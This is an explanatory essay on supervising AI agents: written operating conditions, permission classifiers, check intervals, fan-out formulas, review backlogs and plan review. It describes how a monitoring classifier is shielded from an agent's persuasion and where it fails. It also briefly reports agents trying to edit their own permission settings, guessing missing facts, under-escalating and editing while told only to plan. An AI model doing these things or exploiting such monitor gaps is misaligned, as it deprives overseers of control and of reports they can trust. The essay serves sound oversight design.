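A trading pause takes effect at once, but writing the rule behind it can take years. US regulators approved the price bands as a trial in May 2012 and made them permanent in April 2019, and a committee still reviews the results every year. After the entire stock market halted four times in March 2020, the SEC asked the exchanges to study how the market-wide circuit breaker had worked. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) followed about six months later.

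Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, develop this division of labour into an account of oversight for agents. They argue that approving each action defeats the purpose of having an agent, while looking only at overall patterns reveals some harms too late. The person responsible should therefore also exercise control beforehand, by writing down the conditions under which the agent may act. Baum and colleagues divide these conditions into four parts, which might look like this for an agent that answers customers of the bicycle-parts shop:

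| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Answer every customer within an hour, and put safety complaints first |
| Authorisation boundaries | Refund up to $50, and never change a delivery address after dispatch |
| Considerations | Care more about keeping a regular customer than about saving a small sum |
| Escalation triggers | Ask the owner about injuries, legal threats or any request unlike earlier ones |

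Like the porting guide for Bun, such a page is short enough to read before any action depends on it. A mistake in it would also spread as widely, so it deserves slower reading than any single reply. The owner can test a draft on simulated customers first. The agent must not be able to edit the final version. For the same reason, Anthropic's check blocks Claude's attempts to change its own permission settings.

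Software can enforce the refund limit exactly, but the preference for regular customers depends on the agent's judgement. Baum and colleagues argue that written conditions count as oversight only if some mechanism makes the agent respond to them. They also expect the first version to be incomplete, so the owner periodically compares the agent's record with the conditions and revises them to cover what they left out. Each revision has to reach the agent before the next inspection, or the owner will be judging behaviour that followed the old rules.

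Revision can loosen rules as well as tighten them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements once an agent has demonstrated reliability. This is sensible for frequent actions but harder to justify for rare ones. If an owner has checked 300 refunds and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. An agent that deletes production data twice a month would need more than 12 years to accumulate that many examples.

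Written conditions can also create an illusion of control when the documents and inspection dates don't change what the agent does. Baum and colleagues concede that their approach makes this easier to detect but doesn't prevent it. They reply in part that whoever sets the conditions must answer for harm within their role even if they did nothing wrong, so completing the paperwork is no defence.

### New cases and shared blind spots

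Rules miss cases that their writers did not foresee. Knight had a rule that blocked orders priced more than 9.5% away from the market, but it did not apply to the 212 orders because they were received before the opening for the opening auction. Similarly, an advisory committee to the regulators warned that the five-second pause that worked in May 2010 could be too short after a major news event, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

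Better drafting can't fully solve this. Baum and colleagues give the example of a researcher whose agent may decline unsolicited requests from journalists. When a long-standing collaborator sends such a request as a journalist, the permission no longer makes sense. They argue that fuller wording could not have prevented this, because a new fact can always change what a good reason supports.

One remedy is to decide in advance what happens to anything the rules do not cover. If the agent may do only what is on a list, an unforeseen action waits for a person, whereas it would go ahead under a list of forbidden actions. But useful work waits too, and too many requests bring back approval fatigue. Another remedy is to limit outcomes instead of guarding against particular causes. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one trading desk mistakenly used test data, and it responded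 with fixes for that system. The SEC criticised the firm for preventing only a repeat of that exact problem. A cap on the firm's total position would have covered both accidents if it was low enough.

An automated check that is itself a language model may make the same mistakes as the agent. Anthropic's classifier is a Claude model that judges other Claude models. To keep the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision, Anthropic removes everything the agent writes about its actions, so the classifier sees only the user's messages and the tool calls. In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls made the classifier worse at catching unwanted actions.

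This protects the classifier from the agent's arguments, but it can still reach the same wrong conclusion on its own. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might take a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. An overeager agent makes the same error. The classifier also loses some useful evidence. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's identity or invented it.

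Adding a person who clicks through prompts would catch few of the dangerous commands that the check misses. In the August experiment, the check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those (5%), compared with 15% of the commands that the check blocked. Permissions and spending limits are more independent because they don't depend on anyone's interpretation of what the user meant. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves. Such changes are rare enough for a person to read each one properly. A designer can measure how many errors the check and the reviewer each miss by planting errors of the kind the agent tends to make.

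## Supervising agents while they run

Standing rules and automated checks still leave some decisions that a supervisor has time to catch, such as a release that the shop can reverse for an hour. To catch a bad one, the supervisor has to look in time and act on what they see. The designer therefore has to decide how often the supervisor should look, what should make them step in, and how many agents they can supervise. Most of the measurements come from people who watched dials or controlled robots, but some now come from people who use coding agents.

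### How often to look

The psychologist John Senders used the sampling theorem from communication theory to work out how a person who can read only one instrument at a time should divide their attention among several. If the fastest part of a signal completes W cycles an hour, an observer needs about 2W evenly spaced readings an hour to reconstruct it. An instrument that completes at most one cycle an hour needs a reading every 30 minutes, and one that can complete four needs a reading every seven and a half minutes. The observer should therefore read each instrument at a rate proportional to how fast it can change.

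In *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) filmed the eyes of people monitoring six dials, the fastest of which changed 16 times as fast as the slowest. The main results come from three observers, each filmed for about 11 minutes after ten hours of practice. The observers looked more often at the faster dials, but for each extra cycle a second they added only 1.34 looks a second, instead of the 2 that the theory predicts. They looked at the slowest dial more than three times as often as necessary, and at the fastest somewhat too rarely.

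One possible reason people check slow dials too often is that they forget the readings. Under the theory, the slowest dial needs a look only every 15 seconds or so, but by then an observer who has read five other dials may not remember what it showed. Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, found a similar bias in a prediction task, where people tended to avoid long intervals between samples even when the best strategy called for them. A supervisor with several agents may likewise keep checking a slow, safe one and neglect one that is changing quickly. A written note of each agent's last known state would give the supervisor less reason to do this.

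Most supervisors don't need to reconstruct a signal, only to know whether it has passed a limit. The best time for the next look then depends on the last reading. In a model that Elkind contributed to the 1966 report, the observer looks again when

ρY + n√(1 − ρ²) = L

Y is the last reading and L is the limit, both measured in standard deviations from the signal's average. ρ is the correlation between the last reading and the present value, and it falls from 1 towards 0 as time passes. n sets the acceptable risk that the signal is over the limit by the next look, and is 2.33 for a risk of 1%.

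Suppose an agent always has some failed tool calls, and its supervisor wants to know when the failure rate rises two standard deviations above its average. If ρ falls to 37% in an hour, a supervisor who finds the rate at its average can wait 40 minutes before checking again. If the rate is halfway from the average to the limit, the wait should be 8 minutes, and if it is three quarters of the way, less than 2 minutes. A fixed timetable would waste checks on an agent with an average failure rate and miss one close to the limit.

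Software can monitor a failure rate continuously and send an alert. A person's checks are more useful for things that software measures badly, such as whether the agent is still solving the right problem. Those checks take time, which the sampling theorem doesn't account for.

*On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (Sheridan, 1970) gives a procedure for finding the interval between looks that yields the most value, assuming that the supervisor resets the controls at every look using the best information available. Before looking, the supervisor works out what the look might reveal, what they would change in each case, and how much better the result would be on average than if they carried on with old information. This gain grows over time as the old information becomes less reliable, and the supervisor should look when it outweighs the burden of looking.

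A simplified version needs only four numbers. If each look costs c, the supervisor looks every T hours, problems start at random at a rate of λ an hour, and each does h dollars of damage an hour until someone notices, then

average cost per hour = c/T + λhT/2

The second term contains T/2, the average wait before a look reveals a problem. The cost is lowest when T = √(2c/λh).

Suppose each check takes the owner of the bicycle-parts shop five minutes, worth $5. The agent goes off course about once in ten hours of work and then wastes $100 an hour until a check catches it. Checking once an hour costs the least in total, with $5 an hour going to checks and $5 to undetected problems. Checking every 15 minutes or every four hours would raise the total from $10 to $21.25 an hour. At any interval between 30 minutes and two hours, the total is at most $12.50, so the owner's estimates can be quite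 rough.

The quality of each look matters more. If a look has only a 50% chance of revealing a problem, the best interval falls to 35 minutes and the total rises to about $17. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that each look has an independent chance of revealing the problem. An owner who glances at the same misleading progress report every time will keep missing the same fault. The calculation also doesn't apply to a deleted database, because that damage doesn't build up by the hour.

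### Attention over a long watch

These models assume that the observer is as alert in the third hour as in the first. Research on vigilance, the ability to keep detecting rare signals over a long period, has found that it declines with time. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank clock face in small steps for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed more of these after the first half hour.

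During one recording by Senders and colleagues, an equipment fault left the fastest of six dials without a signal, so it never moved. The observer looked at it 20 times in the first minute, 12 in the second, nine in the third and not at all in the tenth, and spread the spare time over the other five dials. This was an accidental observation of one person, but it shows how quickly someone can stop checking a source that never changes. Ignoring a dead dial is efficient, but a supervisor may stop checking an agent in the same way after it has worked well for a month, shortly before it fails.

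Supervisors can be slow to intervene even after they notice a problem. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reviews research on people in monitoring roles and reports that they take in information more passively and have to reconstruct what the system is doing before they can intervene. In studies of people who supervise several vehicles remotely, the time available to intervene is one of the best predictors of how well they take over, often better than their experience.

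A supervisor who keeps responding to an agent isn't necessarily paying attention to its work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who work with AI agents described long exchanges in which they responded without thinking about the agent's commands or output, as long as it seemed to be reaching the goal. Some did not notice that they had begun checking less carefully, and one realised it only after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

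Short, scheduled checks, each with a particular question to answer, are likely to work better than telling the supervisor to watch the agent all afternoon. Between checks, the supervisor needs alerts. Senders and colleagues cite evidence that people miss fewer signals when the signals are presented to more than one sense, so an urgent alert should make a noise as well as appear on a screen. Urgent alerts also have to be rare, or the supervisor will treat them like a stream of permission prompts.

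### When to step in

People who use Claude Code change how they intervene as they gain experience. Anthropic found in its February 2026 study that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which lets Claude act without asking permission, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions.

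Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action beforehand, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence that people are watching closely. Experienced users may interrupt more because they bring harder tasks, which need more correction. Dhanorkar and colleagues also interviewed experienced developers, who rarely watched their agents work.

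Users also interrupt for different reasons. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some interruptions didn't involve a fault, such as when the user had received enough help (7%), wanted to do the next step personally (7%) or had changed the requirements (5%). These figures don't show how many mistakes passed without an interruption, which a designer would most like to know.

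Outside Claude Code, people are less involved in harder tasks. Some human involvement appeared in 87% of the tool calls that other companies' agents made through Anthropic's API on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. A complex task has more steps, which makes approving each one less practical but also gives the agent more room to go wrong.

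Agents can make up part of the difference by asking questions. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and its questions increased faster than their interruptions as complexity rose. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to collect diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for passwords or access (12%), and get approval for an action (11%).

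Choosing between approaches is often a slow decision, so an agent's questions about it suit a slow supervisor. The agent asks before it builds anything on the answer, and it waits. But an agent can ask only about what it recognises as uncertain. When Claude filled Bun with empty functions, it had misread the request and had no reason to ask. Anthropic adds that Claude may also stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

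A veto window falls between the supervisor interrupting the agent and the agent asking the supervisor a question. The supervisor still has to spot the problem, but the agent announces its planned action, so the supervisor knows where to look.

| | Who has to spot the problem | When it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption | The supervisor, without a prompt | The work is visible and the harm builds up slowly | Nobody is looking, or the harm is complete at once |
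| Veto window | The supervisor, after an announcement | The window is longer than the response time | The supervisor is away, or announcements are too frequent |
| Agent's question | The agent | The agent knows that it is unsure | The agent is confident and wrong |

The length of a veto window should be based on the response times measured in the drills. At the shop, where the supervisor takes 220 seconds to respond, a 30-second window would close too early. Silence is also ambiguous, because the supervisor may approve of the action or may be away. The software could check whether the supervisor is present and, if not, turn the veto window into a hold.

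Several agents may need answers from the same person at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives the example of two coding agents, one of which needs to know which time zone defines a business day for a sales report. That agent can search for the answer itself, which spares the person an interruption but may not work. It can also ask early and work on other parts of the task while it waits. The paper models a person who is available only some of the time and can answer at most one question per period. In that setting, the right time for one agent to ask depends on what the others need, which no agent can judge from its own task. The software that coordinates the agents should therefore decide the order, and an agent that can keep working should usually let one that is stuck go first.

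### How many agents one person can take on

Robotics researchers have a simple formula for the number of machines that one person can handle. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person must attend to it to restore that level. Each robot therefore takes up a fraction IT/(NT + IT) of the person's time, and the fan-out is the number of such fractions that make a whole:

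fan-out = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

The same formula can describe AI agents. If an agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention, it takes up a sixth of the supervisor's time, so the fan-out is 6. While one agent works, the supervisor attends to the other five for 4 minutes each and returns just as the first needs help.

Neglect time is easy to inflate. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can run unattended for longer if it drives more slowly. Current performance can also mislead, because a robot speeding towards its target may be heading into a dead end and will look excellent until it has to turn back. Some ways of lengthening neglect time also lengthen interaction time. A robot that follows elaborate logical instructions may need little attention afterwards, but someone has to spend time writing them.

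The formula also assumes that help arrives the moment an agent needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add waiting time (WT) to the denominator:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each agent waits 6 minutes for attention, the fan-out in the example drops from 6 to 20/10 + 1 = 3.

An agent may realistically have to wait 6 minutes for help, even if its supervisor never misses a request. The table shows what queueing theory predicts if agents need help at random moments and both neglect and interaction times follow exponential distributions.

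| Agents | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait for attention | Agents working at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 1.5 minutes | 2.4 |
| 4 | 60% | 2.6 minutes | 3.0 |
| 5 | 72% | 4.0 minutes | 3.6 |
| 6 | 81% | 5.7 minutes | 4.0 |
| 8 | 93% | 10.4 minutes | 4.6 |

Going from six agents to eight adds only 0.6 of an agent's work and nearly doubles the wait. The table also shows that waiting time depends on the number of agents, which is a problem for the revised formula. Using the wait measured with six agents, the formula gives a fan-out of about 3, but three agents would wait much less. The formula and the table agree at four agents, where a wait of 2.6 minutes gives a fan-out of 4.

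Mau (2007), in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, appears to contradict Cummings and Mitchell. In Mau's analysis, the original fan-out is a lower bound on the maximum team size in practice, while Cummings and Mitchell treat it as too high. The two probably differ over what counts as managing a team. In the table, a supervisor with six agents is still free 19% of the time, so a seventh would get some extra work done. Whether to add it depends on what an agent does while it waits. A robot that stops loses only its own time, but an agent that carries on in the wrong direction does more damage every minute.

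Mau also found that simulated robots surveying an area covered ground much faster when the operator prioritized tasks that would return robots to independent work sooner, instead of taking requests in order of arrival. If one agent needs a yes or no and another needs an hour's design discussion, the supervisor should usually answer the yes-or-no question first.

### An experiment with four drones

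Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting in a simulated military mission. Twelve people each supervised four drones that flew to targets, attacked them and returned to base. Nine were serving officers or in officer training, and nine had some piloting experience, though none had operated real drones. The drones flew themselves. The operator changed their plans when something unexpected happened, checked that each attack was appropriate, and answered questions from a simulated commander. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13.

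Three people worked at each of four levels of automation.

| Level | What the software did |
|---|---|
| Manual | Listed the schedule in a table of text |
| Passive | Showed the same schedule as a coloured timeline |
| Active | Added warnings of busy periods and suggestions for rescheduling attacks |
| Superactive | Showed the timeline, and armed and fired weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds |

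When a drone needed help and the operator hadn't noticed, it waited 264 seconds on average. Once the operator turned to a drone, working out a solution and sending it took 82 seconds. A drone that had to queue while the operator dealt with another waited 35 seconds. The unnoticed problems were often simple, such as a drone that kept circling because the operator had forgotten to have it fire. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one.

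For the busier session, adding these waits to the fan-out formula lowered the predicted capacity by between 36% and 67%, depending on the level of automation, with the smallest reduction at the superactive level. The veto window had relieved the operators of arming and firing, but it did not help them notice that a route had become dangerous, because the software announced only the actions it was about to take. Similarly, a veto window on an agent's emails would not reveal that the agent had stopped answering some customers.

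The most surprising result, from the active level, was that a dashboard full of recommendations can take up operators' attention instead of saving it. The suggestions were meant to prevent overload, but operators became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and neglected the drones. In the busier session, they left problems unnoticed for longer than operators at the superactive level did, and their drones spent more time in the queue.

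With only three people at each level, one unusual operator could have changed the ranking. Unnoticed waits had a standard deviation of 240 seconds and did not differ reliably between the four levels across both sessions. The capacity figures are calculations, since every operator supervised exactly four drones. The finding that unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting is better supported than any comparison between the displays.

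A later revision of the model explains another part of the shortfall. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, argue that neglect time mixes up how long a robot can work alone with how long the person thinks it can. The robot's real ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and the less accurate the person's estimate is, the further actual fan-out falls below that limit. In their study, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out, and the new one was more accurate.

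In the earlier example, a nervous supervisor who checks each agent after 8 minutes instead of 20, and still spends 4 minutes on it, can handle only 8/4 + 1 = 3 agents. An overconfident supervisor who returns after 40 minutes leaves each agent working badly for the last 20. Giving supervisors an accurate record of when their agents have needed help could therefore raise the number they can handle without any improvement in the agents.

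### From robots to AI agents

The formulas apply to similar machines that work independently, and a team of AI agents may be neither similar nor independent. If each of Sumner's 64 copies of Claude had needed five minutes of individual attention, he could have supervised all 64 only if each could work alone for more than five hours, yet they disrupted one another within two minutes. Sumner managed because they shared one guide and one set of instructions, so he could correct them all at once. The number of separate lines of work a person must understand measures their load better than the number of agents.

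Interaction time is also less stable for an AI agent than for a robot. A drone's operator mostly needs to know where the drone is now, but an agent's supervisor has to understand what the agent has done since the last check, which takes longer the more time it has worked alone. Suppose catching up takes two minutes plus one minute for every ten that the agent has worked. After 20 minutes of neglect, the interaction takes 4 minutes and the fan-out is 6, as before. An agent that can work alone for two hours needs a 14-minute interaction, so the fan-out is about 10, whereas a fixed interaction time of 4 minutes would have given 31. However long the agent can run, the fan-out stays below 11. To exceed that, the supervisor needs a faster way to catch up, such as a trustworthy summary.

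Switching between agents adds to the time. Cummings and Mitchell expected operators to spend some time recalling each drone's situation before they could solve its problem. They couldn't tell from mouse clicks when the recalling ended, so they counted it as part of handling the problem. It probably takes longer to switch from a payment system to a marketing email than between identical drones.

Neglect time is the hardest quantity to measure, because a decline in an agent's performance is rarely visible. An agent can go wrong in the first minute and keep working for another 40, so the length of a turn can't be used as a substitute. A designer can instead run typical tasks, have an expert examine the work at several points, and record when each run first needed a correction. If one run in ten needs a correction within 15 minutes, a supervisor who returns every 20 minutes will be late for at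 least one run in ten. The result will apply only to those tasks and that version of the agent.

### When work arrives faster than people can review it

An agent that stops to ask a question makes no further requests until someone answers, so six agents can have at most six questions waiting. An agent that submits finished work for review can start the next task immediately, so there is no limit to how much work can pile up for review.

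If agents submit 12 changes an hour and a reviewer can read 10, the backlog grows by two every hour. After an eight-hour day 16 changes are waiting, and after a five-day week 80, so a new change waits a full working day for review. Working harder for an afternoon doesn't solve the problem, because the backlog starts growing again as soon as the reviewer slows down. Even if arrivals match the reviewer's average speed, the queue tends to lengthen, because reviewers fall behind in busy hours but can't get ahead in quiet ones by reviewing changes that haven't been submitted yet.

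Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Limiting reviewers to 70% also leaves slack for surges. By the formula used earlier for held actions, an item sent to a reviewer who is busy 70% of the time waits 2.3 times the length of an average review, and 3.3 times if 10% more work arrives. For a reviewer who is busy 90% of the time, the same increase raises the wait from 9 times the length of an average review to 99 times. Slack also determines how soon a reviewer recovers from an absence. After an hour's meeting, the reviewer at 70% clears the backlog in about two hours and 20 minutes, while the reviewer at 90% needs nine hours.

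*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed a firm of 802 developers that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Output per developer doubled. By the end of the study period, AI had written about 90% of pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. Compared with early 2025, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

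The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled, so reviewers were not doing twice as much useful reviewing. Pull requests written by AI also waited longer for review than others by the same developer in the same month, even allowing for their size, although they may have been more complex in ways the data don't capture. Late in the study, the company began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by routing work around human reviewers, who had not become faster.

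That doesn't prove that quality suffered. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, and many of the changes may have been too simple to need a comment. Pull requests that undo earlier changes became more common, but more slowly than pull requests in general. However, developers undo only the faults they discover, so counting these pull requests would miss a poor design that causes trouble a year later.

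Public code shows a similar pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had submitted to popular projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Agents wrote 72% of the comments. Maintainers may have read some changes without recording a review, so the share that nobody looked at is probably lower than 61%.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. The rate of human review was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests written with AI than for others, but the gap disappeared after accounting for who submitted them. The rate was lowest among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", falling from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. This suggests that how a person works with agents matters more than whether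 AI wrote a particular change.

A designer can keep the review queue from growing endlessly by limiting the amount of unreviewed work. If the bicycle-parts shop allows its agent five finished changes awaiting review, the agent has to stop at the fifth or turn to something that needs no review, such as tracking down a bug on a test copy. The owner can then see from the agent's idle time how much output is lost for lack of review. A company that has just ordered its developers to double their output may find that loss hard to accept. If it decides to let some changes skip review, it should choose them by their consequences, before the queue fills.

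## Reviewing plans, commitments and finished work

When reviewers can't read everything an agent produces, they should read its slow choices first. There are few of them, and the delay from waiting for approval matters little compared with their effects. Suppose the agent at the bicycle-parts shop needs 200 tool calls to add gift cards. Spending 30 seconds on each call would take the owner 100 minutes, while reading the plan might take ten. A mistake in the plan could also spoil most of the 200 calls.

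Users of Claude Code reject far more plans than permission prompts, but they may not be rejecting the right plans. Experiments suggest that people often can't tell a sound plan from a flawed one.

### How well people judge plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people recruited online worked with an agent on six everyday tasks in a simulation. For each task the agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. One group could edit the plans, another could check and correct each action, a third could do both and a fourth could do neither. Three of the six starting plans had flaws.

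The table compares the group that could do neither with the group that could only edit the plans. The trust figures come from the group that could do neither.

| Task | Starting plan | People who trusted it | Correct results without editing | Correct results with editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% | 10% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% | 66% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% | 36% |
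| Set alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% | 75% |
| Book flights | Sound | 87% | 98% | 92% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% | 3% |

People trusted the flawed plans about as often as the sound ones. Editing reliably improved the results only for the currency exchange, where the plan put two transactions into one step and the agent could perform only one action per step. It reliably worsened the results for the alarms, because some participants spoiled a correct plan. People who could edit also found the work more demanding and felt less confident in the plans, but their trust did not match the plans' quality any better.

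He and colleagues counted trust as misplaced whenever a plan was imperfect. That is harsh on people who trusted the credit card plan, since it usually worked. The currency plan is a clearer case of misplaced trust, because it never worked and 89% trusted it. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models. A better agent would write fewer flawed plans, but there would be more good plans that reviewers could make worse, and the remaining flaws might be harder to spot.

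A reviewer who knows something the agent doesn't can be more useful. In Microsoft's Magentic-UI system, a person and a team of agents agree on a plan before the agents browse the web, handle files or run code. *Magentic-UI* (2025) reports a test on 162 questions in which a language model played the user. Without a user, the agents answered 30.3% correctly. With a simulated user that had notes on each question, including a person's plan for solving it, they answered 51.9% correctly. This user ran on the same model as the agents, so much of the gain probably came from the notes. A simulated user with a stronger model but no notes raised the score only to 42.6%. The test doesn't isolate the effect of reviewing plans, because the simulated user also helped agents that were stuck and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks.

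Microsoft also watched 12 people use the system for an hour each. They often edited the plan before work began, usually to add a preference, and several felt comfortable letting the agents work in the background because of the system's safeguards. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) report in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that ten of the 12 answers from those sessions were wrong on one task, which was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six cases the agent had guessed a child's ticket price that it couldn't find. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Reviewing the plan could not have revealed the guess, because the agent made it only after its search had failed.

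### A procedure for approving plans

The agent should first investigate without being able to change anything. In the coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), the planning component has no tools for changing files. Telling an agent not to make changes while it plans may not be enough. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning feature for Microsoft Excel that initially used one agent for both planning and editing. That agent sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet when it was supposed to be planning. The researchers then gave the planning to a separate agent without editing tools.

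Next, the agent writes down what it intends to do in a form that the supervisor can check. For the gift cards, the plan might contain these entries, followed by a short list of steps:

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Customers can buy a card for $10 to $200 and spend it over several orders |
| Assumptions | Cards expire after a year, and refunds go back onto the card |
| Alternatives | Use the payment company's gift card service, which costs more but needs less code |
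| Irreversible steps | Converting stored orders to a new format, and selling the first card |
| Return for approval if | The work needs another library, changes code outside payments or takes over three hours |

The owner can see the expiry date among the assumptions and remove it before any code depends on it. She then approves the plan or sends it back with comments. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, recommends confirming the goal and scope in this way before work begins, instead of asking only about individual actions as it proceeds.

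The last row of the table matters because the agent will learn things that nobody knew when the owner approved the plan. Magentic-UI checks after each round of work whether the plan still fits, and asks the user to approve any new one. On one set of browser puzzles, it made a new plan in 53% of tasks. Some participants in the user study found it excessive to have to approve a new plan after requesting the change themselves. The shop's software could let the agent reorder its steps freely and ask the owner again only when a change affects the goal, an assumption, an irreversible step or one of the limits.

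The agent may also fail to report one of these events. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) includes "under-escalation" in its classification of the ways delegated work goes wrong. Where possible, other software should detect the event. It can easily detect when the agent installs a library, edits a file outside the payment code or passes the three-hour limit. A guessed price is harder to detect, so the plan should also include instructions for handling missing information.

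When the work is finished, the supervisor compares the result with the plan.

### When to review a choice

A supervisor who reviews an agent's choice too early may lack the information to judge it, and one who waits too long will find that other work depends on it. Reichel and colleagues propose "deliberate pacing", adjusting when and how an agent's work proceeds so that people can oversee it meaningfully. For example, the agent might pause before acting on an important decision, postpone later work until someone has reviewed earlier work, or present its results at a different time. Their November 2026 paper is a research proposal and reports no experiment. They plan to compare pauses before important decisions with continuous monitoring and with review afterwards.

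The paper gives no cost figures, so the ones in this example are invented. The shop's agent chooses a library for handling money and then writes six files an hour that use it. If the owner rejects the library, each of those files costs $20 to rewrite. If the library is a bad choice and she doesn't notice, the shop loses $3,000 when the fault is discovered months later.

At first she has only the library's description to go on, and would miss a bad choice half the time. As the agent tests the library on sample orders she has more evidence, and her chance of missing a bad choice halves every hour. If the choice is bad and she reviews it after t hours, the average loss in dollars is

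loss = (1 − m) × 120t + m × 3,000

where m = 0.5^(t+1) is her chance of missing it.

| Time of review | Files that use the library | Chance of missing a bad choice | Cost of reversing it | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 0 | 50% | $0 | $1,500 |
| After 1 hour | 6 | 25% | $120 | $840 |
| After 2 hours | 12 | 13% | $240 | $585 |
| After 3 hours | 18 | 6% | $360 | $525 |
| After 4 hours | 24 | 3% | $480 | $559 |
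| After 8 hours | 48 | 0.2% | $960 | $964 |

The best time to review is after about three hours, when the evidence gained by waiting longer stops being worth the extra rewriting. The timing needn't be exact, since any review between two and four hours costs at most $60 more than the best one. Because the formula covers only bad choices, how common they are affects whether a review is worth the owner's time, but not when to do it.

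If the agent writes 60 files an hour but the evidence arrives no faster, the best time to review is after 20 minutes. The average loss is still $1,432, only slightly less than the $1,500 from reviewing immediately, because by the time the owner has learned anything useful, too many files use the library for a review to save much.

With an agent this fast, the owner needs to gather evidence before the agent builds on the choice. She could hold the dependent work and have the agent write just three trial files, test them thoroughly on sample orders for an hour, and do unrelated work in the meantime. If she learns as much from the trial as she would have from three hours of normal work, the average loss falls to about $244, however fast the agent writes. Sumner's trial of his porting method on three of Bun's files served the same purpose.

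Commitments to people outside the shop, by contrast, become harder to change all at once. For the terms of the gift cards, this happens at the first sale. The best time to review them is just before then, when the owner knows the most and can still change them freely. The same is true of an order to a supplier or a price quoted to a customer. The agent therefore needs to hold each of these actions for the owner's review, even if it appeared in an approved plan, since the details may have changed in the hours since the owner read the plan.

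### Wrong assumptions, departures and vague plans

A plan can be clear and logical but rest on a wrong assumption. One remedy is to make reviewers look for the assumptions. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. Before giving their final verdict, 45 participants had to work out what the AI had assumed in at least one step. Another 50 had to consider what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A further 59 did both exercises, and 60 did neither.

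People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often and did not report a heavier mental load. The difference in acceptance was statistically reliable only when they were compared with people who imagined a step failing, not with people who did no exercise. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, however, their odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of people who did no exercise. That analysis may have swapped right and wrong answers, because it shows people doing better on the tasks with errors, while the raw figures show them doing worse.

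The evidence for the exercise is therefore weak, but the exercise takes little time. It is probably more useful if the reviewer also checks the most important assumption against a source other than the agent. The shop owner, for example, could ask the payment company whether it allows refunds onto gift cards before the agent spends an afternoon building the feature.

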